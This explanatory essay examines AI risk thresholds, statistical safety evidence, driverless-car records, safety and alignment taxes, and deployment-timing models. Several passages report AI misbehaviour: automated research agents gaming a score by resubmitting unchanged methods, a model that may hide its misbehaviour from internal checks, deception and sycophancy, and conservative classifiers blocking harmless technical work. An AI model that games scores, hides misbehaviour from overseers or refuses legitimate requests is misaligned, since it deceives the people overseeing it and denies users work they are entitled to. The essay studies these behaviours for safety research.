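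Koessler and colleagues propose basing danger thresholds on risk limits. Experts from the private sector were roughly neutral about this proposal (−0.08), while the other experts tended to agree with it (0.70). The survey is weaker evidence on whether AI should have thresholds at all, because Schuett and colleagues did not ask that directly and acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

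### The burden of proof

Once someone has set a limit, the developer has to show that the system is within it. The simplest test is to run the system many times and see whether it ever fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, the developer needs enough trials without a failure for this chance to fall to 5 percent. When p is small, that takes about 3/p trials, which statisticians call the rule of three.

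| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 tasks | 300 tasks |
| 1 in 10,000 drug orders (the hospital's limit) | 30,000 orders |
| 77 injuries per 100 million miles (US drivers) | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers) | 275 million miles |
| 1 in a billion flight-hours | 3 billion flight-hours |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from Kalra and Paddock, who calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it, and that a single death would invalidate the result. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than only show that it is below the human rate, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles and be involved in some 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone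 cannot prove that a car is safe before it goes on sale. The requirement in the last row of the table is even less practical to test, since 3 billion hours is more than 340,000 years.

A safe system can also fail the test. Version C of the dosing system makes one harmful error in 20,000 orders, half the hospital's limit, but it has a 22 percent chance of making no errors in 30,000 orders. If the hospital allows one error, it needs about 47,000 orders to be equally confident, and the system may still make two. The closer a system is to the limit, the more evidence it takes to show which side it is on, so a developer that insists on proof will in practice wait until the system is much safer than the limit requires. Caputo and colleagues recommend such a margin, and say it should be larger where measurement is poorer and where the possible harm is more severe.

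Judging a system's safety from trials assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. If the developer changes the software halfway through, the earlier trials are evidence about a different system. Even a long run of ordinary use is weak evidence of how the system will respond to someone trying to make it fail.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest case in which developers had a working system long before they could show it was safe. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a US Defense Department race. Google started its own project in 2009, and by 2015 its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, almost always with a trained person ready to take over. They had been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Kalra and Paddock report that this was too little driving to compare the cars' injury or death rates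 with those of human drivers.

In October 2015, one of Google's self-driving cars carried a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody at the wheel. Google's project became the company Waymo, which began charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, at first mostly with an employee in the driver's seat. In October 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public there.

People were willing to pay for the rides by the end of 2018, so the cars had probably reached the capability threshold for a taxi before then. Like the pharmacist who recalculates every dose, the employee in the car was a safeguard that used up the savings, because a robotaxi with a paid driver costs at least as much to run as an ordinary taxi. By 2020, Waymo judged the cars safe enough to run without the employee in part of Phoenix. If we accept that judgement, the unsafe interval there lasted about two years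 or somewhat more.

The public evidence came later, in Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), which counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police. Kalra and Paddock put the national average for human drivers at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. With only two events, Waymo's true rate could have been anything from about an eighth of that average to nearly four times it. Waymo rightly suggested comparing only collisions that human drivers would normally report, because people leave many minor ones unreported, but a million miles was still far too few for that comparison.

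On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. One injury is almost no evidence about a crash rate, but a human driver who knew that someone was under the car would not have driven on. Comparing average crash rates leaves out the kind of error a system makes and whether the company's account of it can be trusted, and regulators and the public care about both.

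The accident did not stop the industry. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. In September 2026 Waymo published a comparison covering more than 270 million miles driven through the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Regardless of who was at fault, its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury, 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or worse, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

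The result for all injuries is strong because it rests on many crashes, but the result for serious injuries rests on very few. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer of these crashes at that earlier point. If that is a 94 percent reduction, human drivers would have had about 48 and Waymo's cars had about three. With a count that small, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent, even if the human figure is exactly right, though that whole range is still well beyond parity. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so these figures don't show whether its cars are less deadly than human drivers.

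The comparison may also not extend to other roads and weather. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo has compared its cars with people driving on surface streets, not freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, have since calculated separate human crash rates for freeways so that later comparisons can include them. All five researchers work for Waymo, although they used public police and mileage data. The company therefore has a large part in setting the standard it has to meet, which is the conflict of interest that worried the surveyed experts.

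By 2025, Waymo's cars had probably become safer than the average driver, measured by injuries, on the roads where they operate. They may have reached that point years earlier, before anyone could tell. There is no single date at which driverless cars in general pass this threshold. Waymo still treats each new setting separately. In July 2026 it was preparing to run cars without a driver in four more cities, with its own employees as the first passengers, while its new Hyundai model still had a specialist on board.

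### Deploying early or waiting

If the evidence comes mostly from use, waiting for proof does harm. Kalra and Groves, also at RAND, tried to estimate that harm in 2017. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing driverless cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Across 500 scenarios, the researchers varied how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much travel increases and how safe ordinary cars become.

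RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and account for 80 percent of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulations keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, reaching 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios. It saved more in the long term in all of them, although the difference was sometimes small.

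Kalra and Groves assumed that self-driving cars improve faster the more people use them, because their software learns from varied roads and weather. This assumption makes early deployment look better, but the basic result doesn't depend on it. If a car is safer than the driver it replaces, each mile it drives instead of the human prevents some expected deaths even if the car never improves, unless people travel so much more that the extra miles cancel the gain. Kalra and Groves did not recommend releasing cars that are still less safe than human drivers. The case for doing so would depend on the assumption, because safer cars later would have to justify the extra deaths early on.

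Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time to deploy was probably when the cars were between just better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her husband ran a company that developed driverless vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.) Her worry proved justified for one company, Cruise. Waymo's history also suggests an option between the two policies, which is to start with a small fleet in one city and learn from use while few people are exposed to the risk.

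### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

The argument for early deployment works for cars because each crash does limited harm and is mostly independent of other crashes. One car can kill a handful of people, and an accident in Phoenix doesn't cause another in Atlanta. Past crash numbers are therefore a good guide to future ones. But a faulty update or a cyberattack could affect a whole fleet at once.

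Some uses of general-purpose AI are similar. When a system drafts drug orders for a doctor to approve, any harm falls on one patient at a time. The hospital can count the system's errors, compare them with its doctors' record, and switch the system off. If the system is already better than the doctors, delaying its use leads to more deaths, much as in RAND's model.

The argument fails for harms that are very large and very rare. Compare two systems that each cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. The first causes about 1,000 fatal accidents a year. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people, perhaps by helping someone make a biological weapon. After one year, the developer of the first system knows its death rate to within about 6 percent and has many accidents to learn from. The developer of the second has most likely seen no catastrophe,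 as would also be the case if the system were perfectly safe. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000.

Using the second system does not make it safer either, because its first failure is one that nobody can undo, which leaves no earlier failures to correct. Copies of the same model also share the same faults, so a million conversations are not a million independent tests for a shared weakness. Developers of such systems have to rely on other evidence, such as tests of dangerous abilities and of the safeguards. For these systems, a limit that is stricter for larger accidents, like the Dutch one, makes more sense than parity with a human.

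Cyberattacks may fall in between. Caputo and colleagues expect minor harms from AI hacking to appear before major ones, since attackers will break into weak systems before well-defended ones. Organisations already report many such incidents. Developers could then learn from small failures much as carmakers do, as long as the models don't improve faster than people can notice the incidents and respond.

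## Why safe capability tends to come later

Making a system more capable and making it safe are partly separate jobs. If developers progress faster on capability than on safety, they will have systems that are worth using before they can use them within the risk limit. The length of this unsafe interval depends on how much safety work the system still needs and how quickly people can do it.

### The safety tax function

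In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) draws a curve showing the safety level S needed to avert the danger from a technology at each capability level C. He suggests measuring both by total investment so far, in money or researcher-months, so that S/C is the safety tax. A tax of 10 percent means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability.

The shape of the curve depends on the problem. Some problems need solving only once. Fire-resistant materials, for example, also protect buildings much larger than those they were first meant for, so the curve levels off. Other problems grow with the technology. Each advance in computing gives attackers new ways in, so the need for computer security keeps rising. Many problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but using them always reduces efficiency slightly.

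Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax for a typical technology to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower long-run level. A technology with little power needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine safeguards, because people have already done the research. In between, they have to do the research as well as put the safeguards in place. There could also be several peaks, or none if the safety research finished early.

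The curve also depends on the risk limit, so Cotton-Barratt draws a set of contours, one for each level of risk people might accept. The table below uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, for two risk limits and a developer that always pays a safety tax of 20 percent.

| Spent on capability so far | Safety spending needed, loose limit | Safety spending needed, strict limit | Spent on safety so far |
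|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 (5%) | 15 (15%) | 20 |
| 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,500 (150%) | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 (15%) | 5,000 (50%) | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 15,000 (15%) | 20,000 |

By the last row, the developer has spent four times what the loose limit requires. But when it has spent $1 billion on capability, it is still $300 million short on safety. If it stops improving the system then and can usefully spend $150 million a year on safety, the unsafe interval lasts two years under the loose limit and almost nine under the strict one.

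If the developer keeps improving the system, the amount of safety work needed keeps rising. Suppose it rises by $100 million a year. The developer then closes the gap by only $50 million a year, and the two-year interval becomes six years.

Money can't always shorten the interval. Cotton-Barratt notes that his model leaves out the order in which work has to happen. Some safety work may only be possible once a system reaches a certain level of capability, and some things take time to learn or think through. For example, developers can't test how a finished model responds to attack until they have built it.

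### Where the peak might fall

In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, or beyond human ability but not by an enormous margin. He is discussing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

He expects the tax to be low at first because a system about as smart as a person would have few ways to cause such a disaster. It would struggle to build its own power base, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, since that takes a huge amount of computing power. He also expects the tax to have fallen by the time systems are strongly superintelligent, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment (getting an AI system to do what people want). In the middle period, AI may have automated capability research but not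 safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure and safety research may need a kind of philosophical judgement that capability research does not.

If AI triples the pace of the invented developer's capability work but not its safety work, the safety spending needed rises by $300 million a year while the developer still spends $150 million a year. The gap keeps widening, so the unsafe interval never ends unless the developer slows its capability work. If AI triples the pace of both, the developer closes the gap in two years instead of six, though the system's capability grows as much in those two years as it would have in six.

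Cotton-Barratt's reasons for a low safety tax at first apply only to existential risk. A system with ordinary human skill could help thousands of people commit fraud, so a developer with a strict limit on that harm might face its highest tax much earlier. He also assumes companies will look for systems working against them from the inside, but the search could miss a model that hides its misbehaviour, as METR warned after testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

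The later fall in the tax is less certain than the rise. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that a new approach to building AI could make earlier safety methods obsolete. People would also have to trust moderately superintelligent systems to do the safety research at the stage when he thinks AI is most dangerous. He says he is not very confident in this picture.

### How a cost becomes a delay

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides the burden of aligning a model into three taxes. The performance tax is the ability the model loses compared with an unaligned one. The development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into a sufficiently aligned one.

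Only the time-to-deployment tax is a delay by definition. Leike, who worked at OpenAI, reported that aligning its language model GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could align a model within three months by reusing data and code. But he warned that the same techniques would eventually stop working, particularly once models could do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

A performance tax causes a delay because a system that loses value to its safeguards has to be more capable before it is worth using. In the symbols used earlier, V(x) has to reach v* + c(m), not just v*. Leike suggests measuring this tax by the extra computing power that an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100 percent. If it makes four attempts at 10 percent of tasks and one at the rest, the tax is 30 percent.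 (Leike gives 40 percent, apparently because he counted the first attempt as an extra one.)

Suppose the cost of computing halves every year, and customers will pay no more for the aligned model than for the unaligned one. A 100 percent tax then delays the aligned model by a year, and a 30 percent tax delays it by about four and a half months.

A development tax delays deployment when safety work finishes after capability work. A job of 200 researcher-months takes ten months with 20 people, or two months with 100 if they can divide it up. If they finish before the rest of the system is ready, the work adds expense but no delay. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, an aligned version of GPT-3, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3 itself. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a larger model might take a smaller share of the budget, as long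 as the methods still worked.

Testing can take up much of the effort of making a model safe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how the resources needed to correct one kind of failure grow with model size, in a single family of models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), evaluation took 45 to 71 percent of the processor time, not counting the time spent finding the failures. A safety method can therefore delay a model's deployment even if it doesn't reduce the model's performance.

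### How far safety and capability overlap

Whether alignment training reduces a model's abilities may depend on how the model represents them. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a formula for this. At any layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in certain other directions makes the model better at particular tasks. Alignment training can move the point at most a distance B.

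Young calls the space spanned by the task directions the capability subspace. The tax rate is the squared projection of the safety direction onto this subspace. If an arrow of length one points towards safety, the tax rate is the square of the length of the shadow it casts on the subspace.

For a single task, the geometry fits on a flat map. Let east be the direction of greater capability, and let safety lie at an angle α from east. The shadow has length |cos α|, so the tax rate is cos²α. At 60 degrees, the shadow is half a unit long and the tax rate is 0.25. The developer has to move due north to gain safety without changing capability, and the gain is B√(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87B.

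| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate | Capability change when moving straight towards safety | Safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +B | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5B | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | B |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5B | 0.87B |
| 180° | 1 | −B | 0 |

The name "tax rate" is somewhat misleading. Squaring removes the sign, so angles of 60 and 120 degrees have the same rate, although moving towards safety improves capability at 60 degrees and reduces it at 120. In Young's equation, the rate is 1 at both 0 and 180 degrees. Safety and capability improve together at 0 degrees, so Young's statement that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability at a rate of 1 is true only at 180 degrees. The rate measures how closely safety and capability are connected, but a developer also needs to know the angle to tell whether improving safety raises or lowers capability.

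Young divides the overlap into two parts. The first is incidental and arises because a model has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions. With 100 unrelated tasks and 4,000 dimensions, it adds about 100/4,000, or 0.025, to the tax rate. Doubling the dimensions halves that amount, unless the number of tasks doubles too. The second part comes from the tasks themselves. Persuasive writing and manipulation may use the same skill at modelling a reader's beliefs, and knowledge of chemistry can help with both medicines and poisons. A larger model would not remove this overlap, so the developer might have to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as checking who is asking.

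Some existing results fit the theory. Young cites a training method that avoids the directions that matter for capability and reduces performance by less than 1 percent on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar projection to reduce the tax. But Young acknowledges that other theories could explain such results equally well. A better test, which Young leaves for future work, would measure the overlap in models of several sizes and check whether it shrinks as predicted.

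The formula also assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions, that training changes the model only slightly, and that someone has already found the right safety direction. It describes average behaviour, not the worst case an attacker might find, and Young expects the tax to be higher for safety against attackers.

### Concentrating the tax on risky actions

A very high safety tax may be affordable if it applies to only a few actions. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) makes this point in reply to the worry that competitors who skip expensive safety measures will undercut developers who pay for them. If a fraction p of actions cost k times as much as usual, the total cost rises by a fraction p(k − 1). Treating 1 percent of actions at 20 times the usual cost therefore adds 19 percent. Gooen's own example is a hundredfold cost on one action in 1,000, which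 adds about 10 percent.

If the cost of computing halves every year, a 19 percent increase in cost delays the system by about three months, while treating every action, at 20 times the cost, would delay it by more than four years. The extra money could pay for more checks while the system runs, or for models that developers have vetted more thoroughly.

Gooen's argument requires someone to recognise the risky actions beforehand. Suppose that 1 percent of actions are risky, and that a detector catches 95 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It flags 5.9 percent of all actions, and about five in six of these are harmless. If treating an action makes it cost 20 times as much, the total cost rises by 112 percent, compared with 19 percent if only the risky actions were treated, and one risky action in 20 still goes untreated.

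Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model, uses automated classifiers to check each request and send flagged ones to a less capable model, so users get weaker performance on those requests. At release, this fallback covered every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic described the safeguards as deliberately conservative and acknowledged that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the fallback rate reached 100 percent on one benchmark.

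For its later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that only a narrow set of higher-risk requests falls back to another model or gets blocked. At least in biology, Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5, so Anthropic can let it answer more. The narrow set therefore may not mean that the classifiers have become better at recognising danger. Anthropic also says that precise, robust classifiers are not straightforward to develop.

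Gooen also suggests designing work so that critical actions pass through a few controlled points, just as companies let only a few trusted employees use the bank account. In the hospital, a system can't give a patient a drug without going through the dispensing cabinet, so staff could put the expensive checks there without guessing which requests are dangerous. This works less well when the information itself is dangerous, since users can split a harmful request into parts. Gooen accepts that the argument would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, but doesn't expect it to be.

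### When safety work makes a system more useful

A safety tax can also be negative. Leike reports that people on average preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Pretrained models are hard to use because they aren't trained to help, and alignment training corrected this. However, the comparison did not cover content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

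If a pretrained model is too hard to control to be worth using, training that makes it easier to control may take it past the capability threshold and some of the way to the safe capability threshold. The unsafe interval would then be shorter than if developers began aligning the model only after it became useful. Customers have less reason to pay for some other safety work. For example, a hospital benefits when a model follows instructions more reliably, but gains little when it refuses to discuss pathogens.

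Research on language models does not show that alignment must reduce usefulness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that usefulness falls. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) improved alignment by adding synthetic data to a model's initial training, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Papers also define the tax differently. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only a drop in reasoning performance, so a model that improves has no tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* subtracts the score after training from the score before, so an improvement is a negative tax.

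### Automating safety research

If AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, safety need not fall further behind. In April, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) how alignment could keep up now that models help develop their successors. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment on part of this question in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

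Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small open-weight model, and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or use benchmark questions. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

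For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20 percent.

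This comparison favours the agents because the human researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Even if the agents' ideas are no better than people's, companies can afford to test far more of them.

In a test closer to a company's real situation, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65 percent in automated audits of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, so Sonnet 5 did only part of the alignment work.

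Leike argued that automated safety research could tolerate a large performance tax because it doesn't compete for customers. If the research would normally cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget, a 1,000 percent tax would raise that to only 11 percent. The cost of running the research agents may therefore matter less than whether anyone can measure the failures they are meant to fix.

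The agents need a benchmark to improve on, so they can't fix failures that nobody knows how to measure. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the evidence better.

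Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get, which is close to Cotton-Barratt's reason for expecting a peak. The study suggests that automation could considerably shorten the unsafe interval for familiar failures, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Risk that rises and then falls

An unsafe interval can also end because of changes outside the company that built the system. In the slides for his 2023 talk, Garfinkel describes a risk of AI catastrophe that rises as AI becomes more dangerous, then falls back towards zero if the world avoids catastrophe for long enough. He attributes the fall to better knowledge, defences and constraints. The knowledge includes tests that reliably reveal dangerous abilities and methods that reliably produce safe systems. The defences include countermeasures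 and closer monitoring of AI systems, and the constraints include licensing, emergency government orders and limits on who can obtain advanced chips.

Better defences can bring a system within the risk limit even if its developer does nothing. For example, if the owners of vulnerable software fix its security flaws, the same AI system with the same safeguards can do less damage. Constraints may not make a particular system safer, but they can keep people from using it while it is still unsafe.

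Garfinkel aims to "compress the curve" by lowering the peak and bringing the risk down sooner. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 percent over five years, the total chance is about 8.7 percent. Halving the risk in every year would reduce the total to about 4.4 percent, and so would passing through the same curve in half the time. Partial measures, such as moderately reliable tests or voluntary moratoriums, can therefore help.

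Garfinkel's curve shows the risk people face, while Cotton-Barratt's shows how much safety work developers need to do. If developers did all of that work in time, the safety tax could have a high peak while the risk barely rose. Garfinkel does not predict that the risk will fall. He concentrates on scenarios in which catastrophe is neither certain nor impossible, because effort can make a difference there, and he says it is unclear how strong the protections would have to be.

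## When to deploy, alone and with rivals

A developer whose system is useful but still too dangerous can often make it safer by waiting. But waiting delays the benefits, and a competitor may deploy first. In RAND's study of driverless cars, the delay meant lives lost on the road. If the developer quantifies the losses from waiting, it can calculate a risk limit instead of choosing one in advance.

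### A timing rule for one developer

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p0 be the probability that a system would cause a catastrophe if its developer deployed it today. Safety work reduces this probability at a steady rate k, so after t years it is p(t) = p0·exp(−kt). A successful deployment is worth B, and a catastrophe causes a loss of L. The developer discounts delayed results at a rate d per year.

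Deploying at time t brings B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so its expected value is B − p(B + L). The developer chooses t to maximise the discounted value:

exp(−dt)·[B − p(t)(B + L)]

Waiting slightly longer lowers the risk at a rate of kp per year. Each unit of risk removed is worth B + L, because it replaces a catastrophe with a success. The cost of waiting is d times the value of deploying now. The developer should deploy when the gain no longer exceeds the cost, or kp(B + L) = d[B − p(B + L)], which gives

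p = dB / ((d + k)(B + L))

Suppose p0 is 20 percent, k is 0.5, d is 0.05, B is 1 and L is 9. The developer should then deploy when the risk has fallen to 0.9 percent, which takes 6.2 years.

This is much stricter than requiring the expected benefits to exceed the expected harm. With these numbers, the benefits exceed the harm once the risk drops below B/(B + L), or 10 percent, after only 1.4 years. But at that point the expected value of deploying is zero, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing, while another year of safety work would cut the risk to about 6 percent.

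Faster safety progress makes the rule stricter because the same delay then reduces the risk more. If k rises from 0.5 to 1, the accepted risk falls to about 0.5 percent, but the developer reaches it sooner, after 3.7 years. If k falls to 0.1, the developer accepts a risk of 3.3 percent and waits almost 18 years. If k is zero, waiting achieves nothing, so the developer should deploy at once if the risk is below 10 percent and never if it is above. A company that wants to deploy therefore has an incentive to claim that its safety research has stalled.

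The developer also has to know p0 and k. Nobody can measure a 0.9 percent chance of catastrophe by trying the system many times, so the rule is more useful for showing how the considerations interact than for choosing a date.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose a rival might deploy at any moment, at a rate h per year, and the waiting developer then gets nothing. The chance that the rival has not yet deployed after t years is exp(−ht). Multiplying the developer's value by this chance has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate d, so d + h replaces d in the rule.

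With h = 0.5, the rival has a 39 percent chance of deploying in any given year. The accepted risk rises from 0.9 to 5.2 percent, and the wait falls from 6.2 to 2.7 years.

| Rate of safety progress, k | Accepted risk alone | Wait alone | Accepted risk with a rival | Wait with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 17.9 years | 8.5% | 8.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 6.2 years | 5.2% | 2.7 years |
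| 1 | 0.5% | 3.7 years | 3.5% | 1.7 years |

Even after shortening its wait to 2.7 years, the developer has only a 26 percent chance of deploying before the rival. When two developers compete, people will often end up using the less careful one's system.

In this version, competition cannot push the accepted risk above 10 percent. The developer gets zero if it loses the race, so it has no reason to deploy when the expected value is negative. That changes if the rival's system could also cause a catastrophe.

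### Whose losses count

The best time to deploy depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good success would be. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching immediately is better than never launching unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent.

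Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety improves. His basic model uses the timing rule above with different numbers. Success adds 1,360 years to the average life (B), catastrophe takes away 40 (L), and people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year while they wait (d). The gain from success is therefore 34 times the loss from catastrophe, whereas in the earlier illustration the loss was nine times the gain.

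The next table starts from a 20 percent risk and uses Bostrom's death rate in both columns. The middle column gives his waiting times, and the last column replaces his L with nine times B.

| Yearly fall in risk | Bostrom's values | Catastrophe nine times as bad as success is good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years, launch at 3.4% | Wait 5.8 years, launch at 0.35% |
| 10% | Wait 8 months, launch at 18.6% | Wait 22 years, launch at 1.9% |
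| 1% | Launch at once, at 20% | Wait about 100 years, launch at 7.1% |

If safety improves quickly, people with very different values would choose deployment dates only about three years apart, but if it improves slowly, some would deploy today while others would wait several generations. The rate of safety progress therefore determines how much their ethical disagreement matters in practice.

The main objection is that the model leaves out future generations, which Bostrom acknowledges and leaves to later work. He notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if possible future people also count and delay reduces existential risk. The results also depend heavily on the assumed life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the immediate-or-never choice would fall from 97 to 33 percent.

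### A pause after reaching capability

Bostrom also considers the unsafe interval directly. He distinguishes the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy from any deliberate pause after that. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive work. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them, and to slow as they run out of easy improvements.

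In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25 percent a year for the next year and then at 5 percent a year for five years. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the decline in risk slows to 5 percent a year. The remaining risk is then about 10 percent. Across the paper's scenarios, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

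In the model, a month of safety work achieves most just after AGI becomes available, so it is often best to get there sooner and pause then. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A careful leader would therefore save its caution for when it has a working system. This strategy assumes a burst of safety progress at that point. It also requires the leader to be able to pause when the system is most valuable and rivals may be close behind, because hurrying towards AGI and then failing to pause only makes things worse.

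A fixed date is also less useful if tests can show how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models a developer that tests the system repeatedly and launches only when the results are good enough. Testing lengthened the average wait in four of his eight scenarios and shortened it in the other four, but it improved the expected outcome in all eight. He points out that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

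### Learning by waiting or by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, a disaster reveals this at a random time, and some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

Each year without a disaster is evidence that there won't be one. For example, suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology produces a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to about 8 percent. The best policy is to start with the sectors where the technology could do the least damage and extend it to others slowly at first, then faster.

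Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster can deserve slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector that can't switch back suffers more each year. The following invented numbers, put into their condition for adoption, show the effect:

- A sector produces 1 a year with the old technology and 1.1 with the new one. After a disaster, the new one would also do 1.6 of damage a year.
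- The disaster rate is again 10 percent a year if the technology is harmful, and the sector has an even chance of being stuck with it.
- The old technology grows at 1 percent a year and the new one at 3 percent, and the planner discounts the future at 5 percent.

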